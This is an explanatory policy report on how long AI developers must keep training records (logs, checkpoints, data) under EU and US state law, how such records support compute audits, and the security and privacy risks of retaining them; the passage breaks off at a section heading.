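# Retained AI training records as a security and privacy risk

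## The records of a training run and the duties to keep them

A developer makes a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months using a stream of data to adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Training records are the stored traces of that run. They include the software's progress logs, the data centre's records of which chips were busy and how much electricity they used, and copies of the weights that engineers save so they can resume the run after a crash.

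Some laws now apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, or compute, counted in arithmetic operations. An auditor cannot determine that amount from the finished model, so checking it requires training records. Auditors would like detailed records kept for years, because doubts about a model can arise long after its release. The developer's security staff want less detailed records, deleted sooner, because deleted files cannot be stolen. Its privacy lawyers want the same, because the storage limitation principle in European data-protection law lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of holding it requires.

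The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), contains both sides of this conflict. Developers who sign it promise to keep certain documents for ten years and to guard the model's weights. The duty to guard the weights ends only when the developer publishes or securely deletes them, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the EU's AI law. A retention duty, meaning a legal or agreed obligation to keep stated records for a stated time, can therefore be nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on which records it covers.

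### What a run leaves behind

Training records fall into five classes, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove about compute.

| Class of record | Contents | What it proves about compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run logs and settings | Readings of error and speed at each step; model size, batch size, learning schedule, random seed | The figures for calculating the total, provided they are genuine |
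| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights partway through training, usually with the optimizer state needed to resume | That training passed through these states |
| Data and its order | The training material in the sequence in which the model met it | How much material the run consumed, and which |
| Cluster and power accounts | Which chips ran which job and for how long; electricity use | A ceiling on the operations that the hardware could have performed |
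| Written summaries | Totals and descriptions for a regulator or the public | What the developer claims |

The optimizer is the algorithm that computes how far to move each weight. Its state is a set of running averages, and training cannot resume exactly where it stopped without them.

Settings, ordered data and checkpoints are more valuable together because they allow someone to repeat the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs and called this bundle the training transcript, written T = {M, D, W}. M is the metadata needed to reproduce the run, including the settings and the random seed; D is the ordered sequence of data batches; W is the collection of checkpoints. The proposal relies on M and D almost determining the final weights. Shavit thought it plausible that a developer would find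 it very hard to invent a different history ending in the same weights, because there are so many possible sets of weights.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Training a model with 5×10¹¹ parameters on 3.33×10¹³ tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text, takes about 10²⁶ operations. This figure comes from the usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction.

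Suppose the run takes one million steps of 33.3 million tokens each, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for 1,000 checkpoints in all. Each checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working weight, four for a more precise copy of it and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. One checkpoint is about 7 terabytes, and the full set is about 7 petabytes. The token data, at four bytes a token, takes about 133 terabytes. Logs, at a kilobyte per step, would add only one gigabyte, so checkpoints make up about 98% of the archive.

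A segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints, and an inspector can rerun one without repeating the rest. In this example, a segment takes about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the whole run. At the speed Shavit assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10¹⁵ operations a second, a thousand chips would need a little over a day to rerun a segment and more than three years to repeat the whole run. Real jobs run below that peak speed, so both would take longer.

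### When a record counts as evidence

The evidential value of a record is how well it lets an outsider detect a false or incomplete claim about a training run. It depends on whether the record is authentic, whether it is complete, and whether someone can check it by re-running part of the training.

Inspectors can't assume that training records are authentic, because most are ordinary files on disks controlled by the company under inspection. The standard remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The hash changes if the file changes, and no one can rebuild the file from it. A developer that hands over a hash early can keep the file secret but can no longer swap it for another. Shavit proposes an additional check in the hardware. At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly pause the work, copy whatever portion of the weights is in the chip's memory and hash the copy.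 The hash would go into storage that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the inspector trusts. The developer would later have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data batches before training starts. The developer cannot yet know which weights the chips will log, so it cannot tailor a false history to fit them. This works less well for some reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts supply the training data during the run, and Shavit had no obvious way to extend the method to such cases.

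Completeness is harder to verify, because a genuine record of one run gives no information about another run that the developer never mentioned. A developer might also split the run in the worked example and report it as ten separate runs of 10²⁵ operations, each "initialised" with the weights at which the last one ended. To prevent splitting, Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which an inspector can confirm. To detect hidden runs, Shavit proposes sampling chips. By Shavit's calculation, an inspector would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27×10²⁶ operations within 30 days in a company with 100,000 chips. Sampling would require more record-keeping, since a developer would have to keep transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, including small ones. Without a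 matching transcript, nobody can tell whether a fragment of weights came from a large run or a small one.

An auditor can use cluster accounts to subtract the chip-hours of disclosed runs from the total and ask about the remainder. The accounts don't show what each job was, and Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell a chip that is training a model from one that is running, say, a climate simulation.

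Re-running is the strongest test of the three, and it requires a transcript. The method comes from research on "proof of learning", which aimed to show who had trained a given model. The inspector picks some pairs of adjacent checkpoints, loads the earlier one, feeds in the recorded data batches and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. Small hardware-level differences accumulate and prevent an exact match, so the inspector accepts any result that satisfies ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one, and the tolerance ε depends on the hardware noise and the number of steps. In Shavit's design, the test runs on a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both parties trust, so that the inspector never sees the raw files.

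The method has a known weakness. Later researchers built false transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning check. A regulator faces a tougher opponent than that research assumed, a developer who knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on faking another than the original run cost. Shavit left a provably secure protocol as an open problem. In the meantime, the inspector has an advantage because the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which checks will follow.

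A written summary fares badly on all three tests. An auditor cannot re-run a sentence.

### What the law makes developers keep

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 53* has required providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Most open-source models are exempt. Under *Annex XI*, the documentation must include the computing resources used for training ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. It must also describe the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points and the methods of cleaning and filtering. Most of the retention periods are in the safety chapter and the *Transparency Chapter* of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission,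 2025), whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the transparency chapter's ten-year retention commitment does not bind it.

In the United States, the duties come from state law. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing on the signed Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*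 describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports under the California and New York laws as identical. This suggests that California has the same retention rule as New York, though anyone relying on it should confirm it in the statute.

The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main run in the worked example reaches that threshold, so almost any further training would push the total above it. Whether the laws apply could therefore depend on the records of training done after the main run.

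| Text | Status | What the developer keeps | Period | Summaries or raw records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 54, Annex XI | In force since August 2025 | Technical documentation | None in Article 53; under Article 54 a non-EU provider's representative keeps a copy for 10 years after placing on the market | Summaries |
| European Commission, Code, Measure 1.1 | Voluntary | Model documentation, with earlier versions | Until 10 years after placing on the market | Summaries |
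| European Commission, Code, Measure 10.1 | Voluntary | Descriptions of architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and safety measures | At least 10 years after placing on the market | Summaries |
| European Commission, Code, Measure 9.4 | Voluntary | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | Incident files, not training records |
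| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years, if the rule matches New York's | Summaries |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years | Summaries |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Unredacted information; audit reports | 5 years; for audit reports, deployment plus 5 years | Summaries and audit findings |

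Both chapters of the Code start the ten years when the model is placed on the market, which under the AI Act means its first supply on the EU market. Accounts of the Code differ on this point; the Future of Life Institute dates the period from the model's "initial release" in one passage and gives no starting point in another. Under the Code, neither the end of training nor a launch outside the EU starts the period, so a developer that finishes a model in 2026, sells it in America in 2027 and brings it to Europe in 2028 has to keep the documents until 2038. The period does not start for a model that a laboratory trains and uses only for its own research. Superseded versions of the transparency documents have to be kept only until the model's ten years end, so a developer that replaces a version in year nine has to keep the old one for one more year.

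The same overview applies the ten years to "detailed records of safety and risk management activities", which is broader than the Code's sentence. That sentence follows a list of four descriptions. The next paragraph of the European Commission's text tells signatories to track processes, key decisions and justifications, but states no period for keeping them.

The state laws also leave gaps in their retention duties. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish its safety framework and transparency reports. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law specifies when the five years begin, though publication is the natural reading. New York's penalty clause lists four failings, including failure to publish a required document and failure to report an incident, but failure to keep the unredacted information is not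 among them. Illinois developers must keep each audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* repeats this phrase without comment. If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, a developer that always has one deployed can never discard a report.

Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes an outdated duty to keep testing records for as long as the model is in use plus five years. This matches the version of the law enacted in 2025, which the 2026 amendment repealed and replaced. A compliance team that followed the older description would keep far more than the statute requires.

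### Whether any law demands the raw records

None of the EU, New York or Illinois provisions requires a developer to keep raw logs, checkpoints or training data so that someone can audit its compute. The same is true of California's law to the extent that it matches New York's. This finding covers only those jurisdictions. Several provisions come close to such a requirement and need closer examination.

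Annex XI requires a compute figure, but a developer can supply the total without showing how it was calculated. The energy figure is not a dependable check on that total, because the EU AI Act lets a provider that does not know the energy consumption estimate it from the computational resources used. An auditor comparing the two figures would then have no independent check. The Transparency Chapter has signatories control their documents for quality and integrity and protect them from "unintended alterations", but this does not prevent deliberate alterations. No measure in that chapter calls for a hash or any other commitment at the time of training.

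*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep documentation for ten years, but only for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes uses such as recruitment. The rule applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Code does cover some raw material, because the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples come from tests of the model's behaviour and give little information about how much compute went into the model.

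Illinois comes nearest to requiring developers to keep training records. Its auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, though the developer can require them to review the materials on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. But the audit covers compliance with the framework and reporting rules, and auditors can see only records that still exist. The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to keep the underlying records until the auditor arrives. New York dropped third-party audits from its bill before it passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the state's financial regulator may still consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Regulation could therefore change the position there, but a duty to report more would not by itself require developers to keep the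 evidence.

Going by the wording of these texts, the developer in the worked example could delete all 1,000 checkpoints and the token data on the day of release and still comply, as long as it kept a document stating a total of 10²⁶ operations.

Proposals, rather than statutes, call for raw records, and Shavit's specifies them most exactly. Shavit wants inspectors to catch a forbidden run within months of its end, and would have developers store the transcripts only until an inspector has checked them. Shavit already worried about the cost of that storage. He thought developers would accept a 1% overhead on their training budget far more readily than 20%, and called for cheaper checks that could replace retraining. The long retention periods in law apply to a few files of prose and totals, while the petabytes in Shavit's scheme would be kept only briefly. A rule that required developers to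 keep full transcripts for ten years would go beyond both.

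## What a thief could learn from the records

A thief who gets into a developer's archive can take the model's weights or its training recipe, which includes the architecture, data mixture, schedules, and the fixes engineers found by trial and error. Someone who copies the weights can run the model almost at once, on far fewer chips than it took to train. The recipe takes longer to use because the thief still needs chips and data, but it also helps with later models. A criminal group or a state short of chips would probably want the weights, while a rival laboratory with its own data centres might well prefer the recipe.

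Weights are also much larger than most of the recipe, and security staff can notice or cap a large transfer. The table below uses the worked example of a 10²⁶-operation run and assumes a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection. The sizes for settings, notes and cluster accounts are rough guesses.

| Record | Size | Copying time | What it gives a rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settings and schedules | Kilobytes | Under a second | Architecture, batch size, learning schedule |
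| Loss curve and speed log | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | How well the method works and where it went wrong |
| Data mixture | Kilobytes | Under a second | Sources, proportions and filters |
| Token data in order | 133 terabytes | 12 days | Finished training material |
| Notes on crashes and restarts | Megabytes | Under a second | Fixes, and the ideas that failed |
| Cluster accounts | Megabytes to gigabytes | Seconds | Number of chips, their efficiency, dates of runs |
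| One checkpoint, working weights only | 1 terabyte | 2 hours | The model as it stood at that step |
| One checkpoint with optimizer state | 7 terabytes | 16 hours | The same model, ready to resume training |
| All 1,000 checkpoints | 7 petabytes | 21 months | The model's whole history |

A cap on outgoing traffic would do a good deal to protect the checkpoints and nothing to protect the logs.

### Settings and loss curves

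A rival with a settings file would learn the developer's decisions, such as the number and width of the model's layers, the batch size and the learning rate schedule, but not the reasons for them. Many of these settings are conventional. The useful entries are the unconventional ones, because a developer would be unlikely to risk a large run on an unusual choice that it had not tested.

Records from a series of small runs can be worth more than the record of a single large one. Developers train such series to predict how a large model will turn out. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted theirs with this formula:

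L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which would put the worked example's final loss at about 1.80. The constants change with the data and the architecture, so each developer has to find its own. A thief who had N, D and L from a few dozen small runs could fit all five constants and work out how to divide a much larger budget between parameters and tokens, without paying for any of the experiments. Shavit's chip-sampling plan would create some of these records as a by-product, because it includes transcripts of small runs.

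Outsiders got an unusual chance to analyse OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of loss in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Within two days Cotra and Denain (2026) had analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Using only one loss figure for each of 13 models, they found that loss began to fall roughly seven times as fast in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year.

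Other readers drew conclusions about strategy. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts GPT-4o and o1 at almost the same loss, 0.904, although o1 scored 142.5 on a composite index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. A competitor could infer that OpenAI got the improvement from reinforcement learning on a base model of about the same strength, and could shift its own budget accordingly.

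None of this showed how OpenAI had sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gave the mundane explanation that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That explanation rests largely on public statements that predate the chart. OpenAI's test text was also small, and thezvi reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement.

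A rival with only the final loss of each model could tell how far along the developer is and how fast it is progressing. The step-by-step loss curve from a training run would also reveal some of the method. A steep late drop usually means the engineers lowered the learning rate at that point. A small jump can mean they changed the data, and a spike followed by a return to earlier steps means they restarted the run.

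Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. According to 机器之心, the curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Anthropic's strongest released model stood at 0.237, so competitors now know roughly how far the company's private work runs ahead of its products. (Its scale differs from OpenAI's, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

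Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. This suggests that the 10²⁶ thresholds in American state law may miss some of the strongest models. A compute total, which looks like the most harmless item in a regulator's file, becomes more sensitive beside a loss figure because the two together indicate how efficient the training method is.

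Both companies chose what to put in their charts, so the charts suggest what a developer is willing to disclose. Anthropic was more guarded when outside evaluators chose the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

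### The data mixture

Apart from the weights, the data records may be the most valuable part of the archive. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better model design. The gains were mostly independent, and adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in test scores. If private recipes behave the same way, a thief could combine a stolen data mixture with its own architecture and keep most of the benefit.

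That experiment was ten million times smaller than the worked example, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds at the larger scale. Poor text harms a small model more than a large one, which has capacity to spare. Many changes in model design mattered because they made larger training runs possible, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations cannot measure that benefit. For a rival about to attempt its first very large run, the settings and crash notes could therefore be worth more than those figures indicate.

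The data mixture, a list of sources, proportions and filters, fits on a few pages, and a competent rival could use it to rebuild whatever came from the public web. The 133 terabytes of token data would also contain licensed material and text that the developer paid people to write or generated with other models, which a rival could not rebuild from the list.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly all of these records for its OLMo models, including the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Its paper on the second generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), shows why the records are more useful together. The engineers traced some sudden spikes in the loss to batches that contained long runs of repeated text, then filtered out documents in which a short sequence repeated 32 times or more. The log alone would have given them the step at which the loss jumped,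 but they needed the order of the data to find the cause.

Training the larger OLMo models, which have 32 billion parameters, took roughly 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the total in the worked example, so their publication does not show that an equally open record of a leading company's run would be harmless. But a thief would gain nothing by stealing the many settings and fixes that rivals can already download.

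### Crash notes and cluster accounts

Meta published the best-known set of crash notes in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model of 175 billion parameters trained on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The engineers' logbook covers about two months. In *OPT*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted at least 35 manual restarts in that time and more than 100 machines that the team had to take out of service. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also lowered the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3 and briefly tried a simpler optimizer.

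Only notes preserve details like the abandoned optimizer. A reader who saw only the final settings might have spent a week of computing time on the same optimizer before abandoning it too. The OPT logbook is now mostly of historical interest, since later public papers cover its problems and better remedies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no such notes for their current models, whose training runs are larger and presumably fail in ways outsiders haven't seen.

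Cluster records would interest a state as much as a competitor. They show how many chips there are, where they are, how much power they draw and how much of their capacity goes unused. Meta's team reached up to 147 trillion operations a second on each chip, about 47% of the chip's peak, and a rival reaching only 30% on similar equipment would want to know how. The records also date each run. From release dates and the loss chart, gw estimated a window of five to six months between two of OpenAI's recent large models. Someone with the cluster records would have the dates to the minute, even for models the company has not announced.

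### Checkpoints

For most purposes, a checkpoint from near the end of a training run is equivalent to the finished model. In the worked example, a thief who copied the last checkpoint would avoid paying for 10²⁶ operations, which is about 70 million chip-hours and $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. This estimate assumes a peak speed for the H100, use of 40% of that speed, and a price of two dollars per chip-hour.

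A checkpoint from pretraining can be more useful to some thieves than the released model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, so the checkpoint lacks that training. It is also a better starting point for further pretraining than the released model, particularly if the engineers saved it before lowering the learning rate.

The optimizer state makes a stolen copy easier to train further, but a thief can manage without it. Its running averages rebuild during a period of fresh training, with some instability. An inspector, however, needs the original state to re-run a segment accurately. Deleting optimizer states to frustrate thieves would therefore hinder inspectors much more than thieves.

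Having 1,000 checkpoints is not 1,000 times as valuable as having one, because the early ones are much weaker models and the last few are nearly interchangeable. A large number helps a thief mainly because each additional file is another that somebody may have stored carelessly.

### What outsiders and insiders have reached

Most of the public cases at AI developers concern know-how. In early 2023 an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder apparently did not reach training data, algorithms or results. Staff discussions like these most resemble the crash notes. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of the intrusion the following year from the *New York Times*. It is not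 publicly known how long the intruder had access.

A second intrusion at OpenAI, in June 2026, went deeper than the first. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, reached OpenAI's internal environment on GitHub, a service for storing software. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers started on 23 June and reported the problem the next day, and OpenAI closed the gap within 14 hours of their report. The known access lasted hours, but the gap may have been open much longer, because a fix for one of the underlying weaknesses had been available for about a year.

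Insiders can steal files over a much longer period. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, and police arrested him in March 2024, about 22 months after he began copying. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

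A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. The court had set sentencing for 1 September, and by October Ding was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Some accounts of the October sanctions still describe him as a convicted spy, which is out of date. The judge thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it ran for eleven months at one of the world's most capable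 technology companies.

Departing employees are a related worry. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models that July, shortly before he was to join OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Because these are only allegations, they deserve less weight than the Ding verdict. Such disputes are common enough that lawyers offer advice on them. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several disputes over material taken in an employee's last days, and lists architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the secrets at risk.

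Suppliers have exposed records too. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies, had left project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in files that anyone with the link could open. The documents held instructions to the people who wrote and graded training examples, so they revealed part of how these companies produced data for the later stages of training. Scale AI turned off public sharing after the report, and it is not clear how long the files had been open.

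These cases are better evidence about where know-how accumulates and who can get at it than about archives that developers keep for auditors, since none of them involved such an archive.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Defences that keep out an opportunist may not keep out a state, so a retention rule needs a way to specify which attackers the records must be protected against. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels (SL) for model weights, which it described as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences are likely to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts the number of distinct routes of attack at 38.

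| Level | Strongest attacker that the defences should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by states with leading cyber forces |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level, SL5, into a usable standard for AI data centres. Its definition of SL5 assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

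Leading developers appear to be well short of that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. If they are right, a determined state could probably steal either company's weights, whether or not a law required the company to keep an archive.

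A retained checkpoint is a set of weights, so it needs at least the protection that the developer gives the model it sells. That should be easier in one respect, because an archived checkpoint can stay offline until an inspector asks for it, while a model on sale has to answer users' requests all day, on many machines. Developers may not always store weights this carefully, though. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, although developers are increasingly confining them to data centres.

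The 2024 levels do not cover logs, data mixtures or notes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds five parallel "insight security levels" for these and lists 44 routes of attack in nine groups. This know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could therefore protect its weights at level 3 and its training logs much less well. The Hacktron case suggests such a gap. Three people using a commercial AI model reached a store of OpenAI's methods in about two days, and the reports don't indicate that they came near the weights.

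A retention duty that requires "SL3" or "SL4" would define the protection for checkpoints but not for logs, so it would also have to set an insight level.

### What a retention duty adds to the risk

Developers keep many of these records even when no law requires it. Engineers consult old logs when they plan the next run, the data team reuses its filters, and the company has to store the weights of any model it sells. One could argue that a retention duty therefore only makes developers keep the records longer, adds copies and makes their location public, and that its critics blame it for a risk that already exists.

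The objection is largely right about existing laws, which require summaries. For raw records, its force depends on how much risk the extra years and copies add. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of an archive has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, independent of other copies and years. The chance of at least one theft from k copies over t years is then 1 − 0.98ᵏᵗ. A single copy that the developer keeps for three years for its own purposes has a 6% chance of theft. Keeping it for ten years raises the chance to 18%, and keeping a second copy for the same ten years raises it to 33%. In this example, the second copy adds more risk than the seven extra years.

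The real difference is probably larger, because the calculation gives a theft in year nine the same weight as a theft in year one. Know-how loses value over time, so most of the harm from the extra years comes when the records are worth least, whereas a second copy is exposed from the first day. But if both copies are in the same building behind the same passwords, an intruder who reaches one will probably reach both, so the second copy adds little risk.

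How much a duty adds also varies by record. Developers publish little about their housekeeping, so the middle column below is an estimate.

| Record | Would the developer keep it anyway? | What a ten-year duty for raw records would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final checkpoint | Yes, while the model is in use | Little at first; years of exposure after the model's retirement |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A few; it would delete most to save space | Hundreds of further copies, the late ones nearly complete models |
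| Logs of the main run | Usually | Extra years |
| Logs of small and failed runs | Patchily | A full map of what the developer tried |
| Ordered token data | Often only the raw sources and the code to process them | A finished dataset that a rival could use at once |
| Notes on crashes and restarts | Yes, but scattered over messages and documents | One collected account |

Several of these rows have the same cause, which is that a training transcript gathers a developer's know-how in one place. Without a transcript, that know-how is hard to steal whole because it is spread across many systems, and a thief who gets into one finds the code without the data, or the logs without the explanations. A transcript that lets an inspector repeat the run would let a rival repeat it too. A duty to assemble a transcript that would not otherwise exist therefore adds a large risk, even if the developer already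 held every item in it.

Knowing where the records are gives an attacker little new information if they stay with the developer, since any intelligence service already knows where OpenAI and Google are. A fixed retention period does help a patient attacker, who can count on the file still being there in year eight. If the duty requires sending a copy to a regulator or another custodian, that creates a new target, possibly one that holds the records of several developers.

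Keeping fewer records is not always safer. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to preserve logs so that investigators can respond quickly to a suspected theft. The logs they mean show who opened which file and contain no training recipe. A developer that deleted them along with everything else would find it harder to notice another theft like Linwei Ding's.

Gathering the training records in one place can improve security. RAND says that a developer can centralise and secure weights, but that insights are far harder to contain. A developer that had to collect its logs, notes and data in one guarded store would at least know what it held and who had looked at it. But the engineers' working copies would still be in the old places. The developer would be safer only if it also deleted or locked those copies, and a duty to keep records gives it no reason to do so.

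## Whose personal data the records expose

Training records can also harm people who have never dealt with the developer. Their résumés, passwords or medical details may be in the training data, and the model's weights may retain fragments of them. Authorised access can harm these people too, because an inspector who opens a data sample reads whatever personal details it contains, and a regulator that stores a copy then holds those details as well.

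### Stored samples of web data

Companies rarely let outsiders search their training data, so the best evidence comes from public collections that researchers built in much the same way. One of the largest is DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models. Researchers assembled it in 2023 from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web.

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded 12.8 million samples, a random 0.1% of CommonPool, in April 2025. They used software to read any text in the images and to flag likely names, addresses and identity numbers, then checked flagged samples by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name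 and condition.

The researchers' most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search led to 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found an online profile or news report that matched the document on at least three details, such as employer, city and year of graduation. Two-thirds of the 168 included a physical address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Extrapolating to the whole collection gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed any résumé without the right keywords.

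Web text also contains working passwords and access keys. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords, scanned the December 2024 Common Crawl archive, which covers 2.67 billion pages. The scanner tested each candidate password or key against the service it belonged to and counted only those that worked. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages. Nearly 1,500 were keys to Mailchimp, which businesses use to email their customers, so a single key might expose a whole customer list.

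Despite the title, the company scanned the public archive, not the files of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The count therefore reflects the data developers start with, before any cleaning. Credentials are also the easiest of these leaks to repair because, unlike a date of birth, they can be cancelled or replaced. Truffle Security worked with the affected services to do this for several thousand of them.

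### Why filtering misses so much

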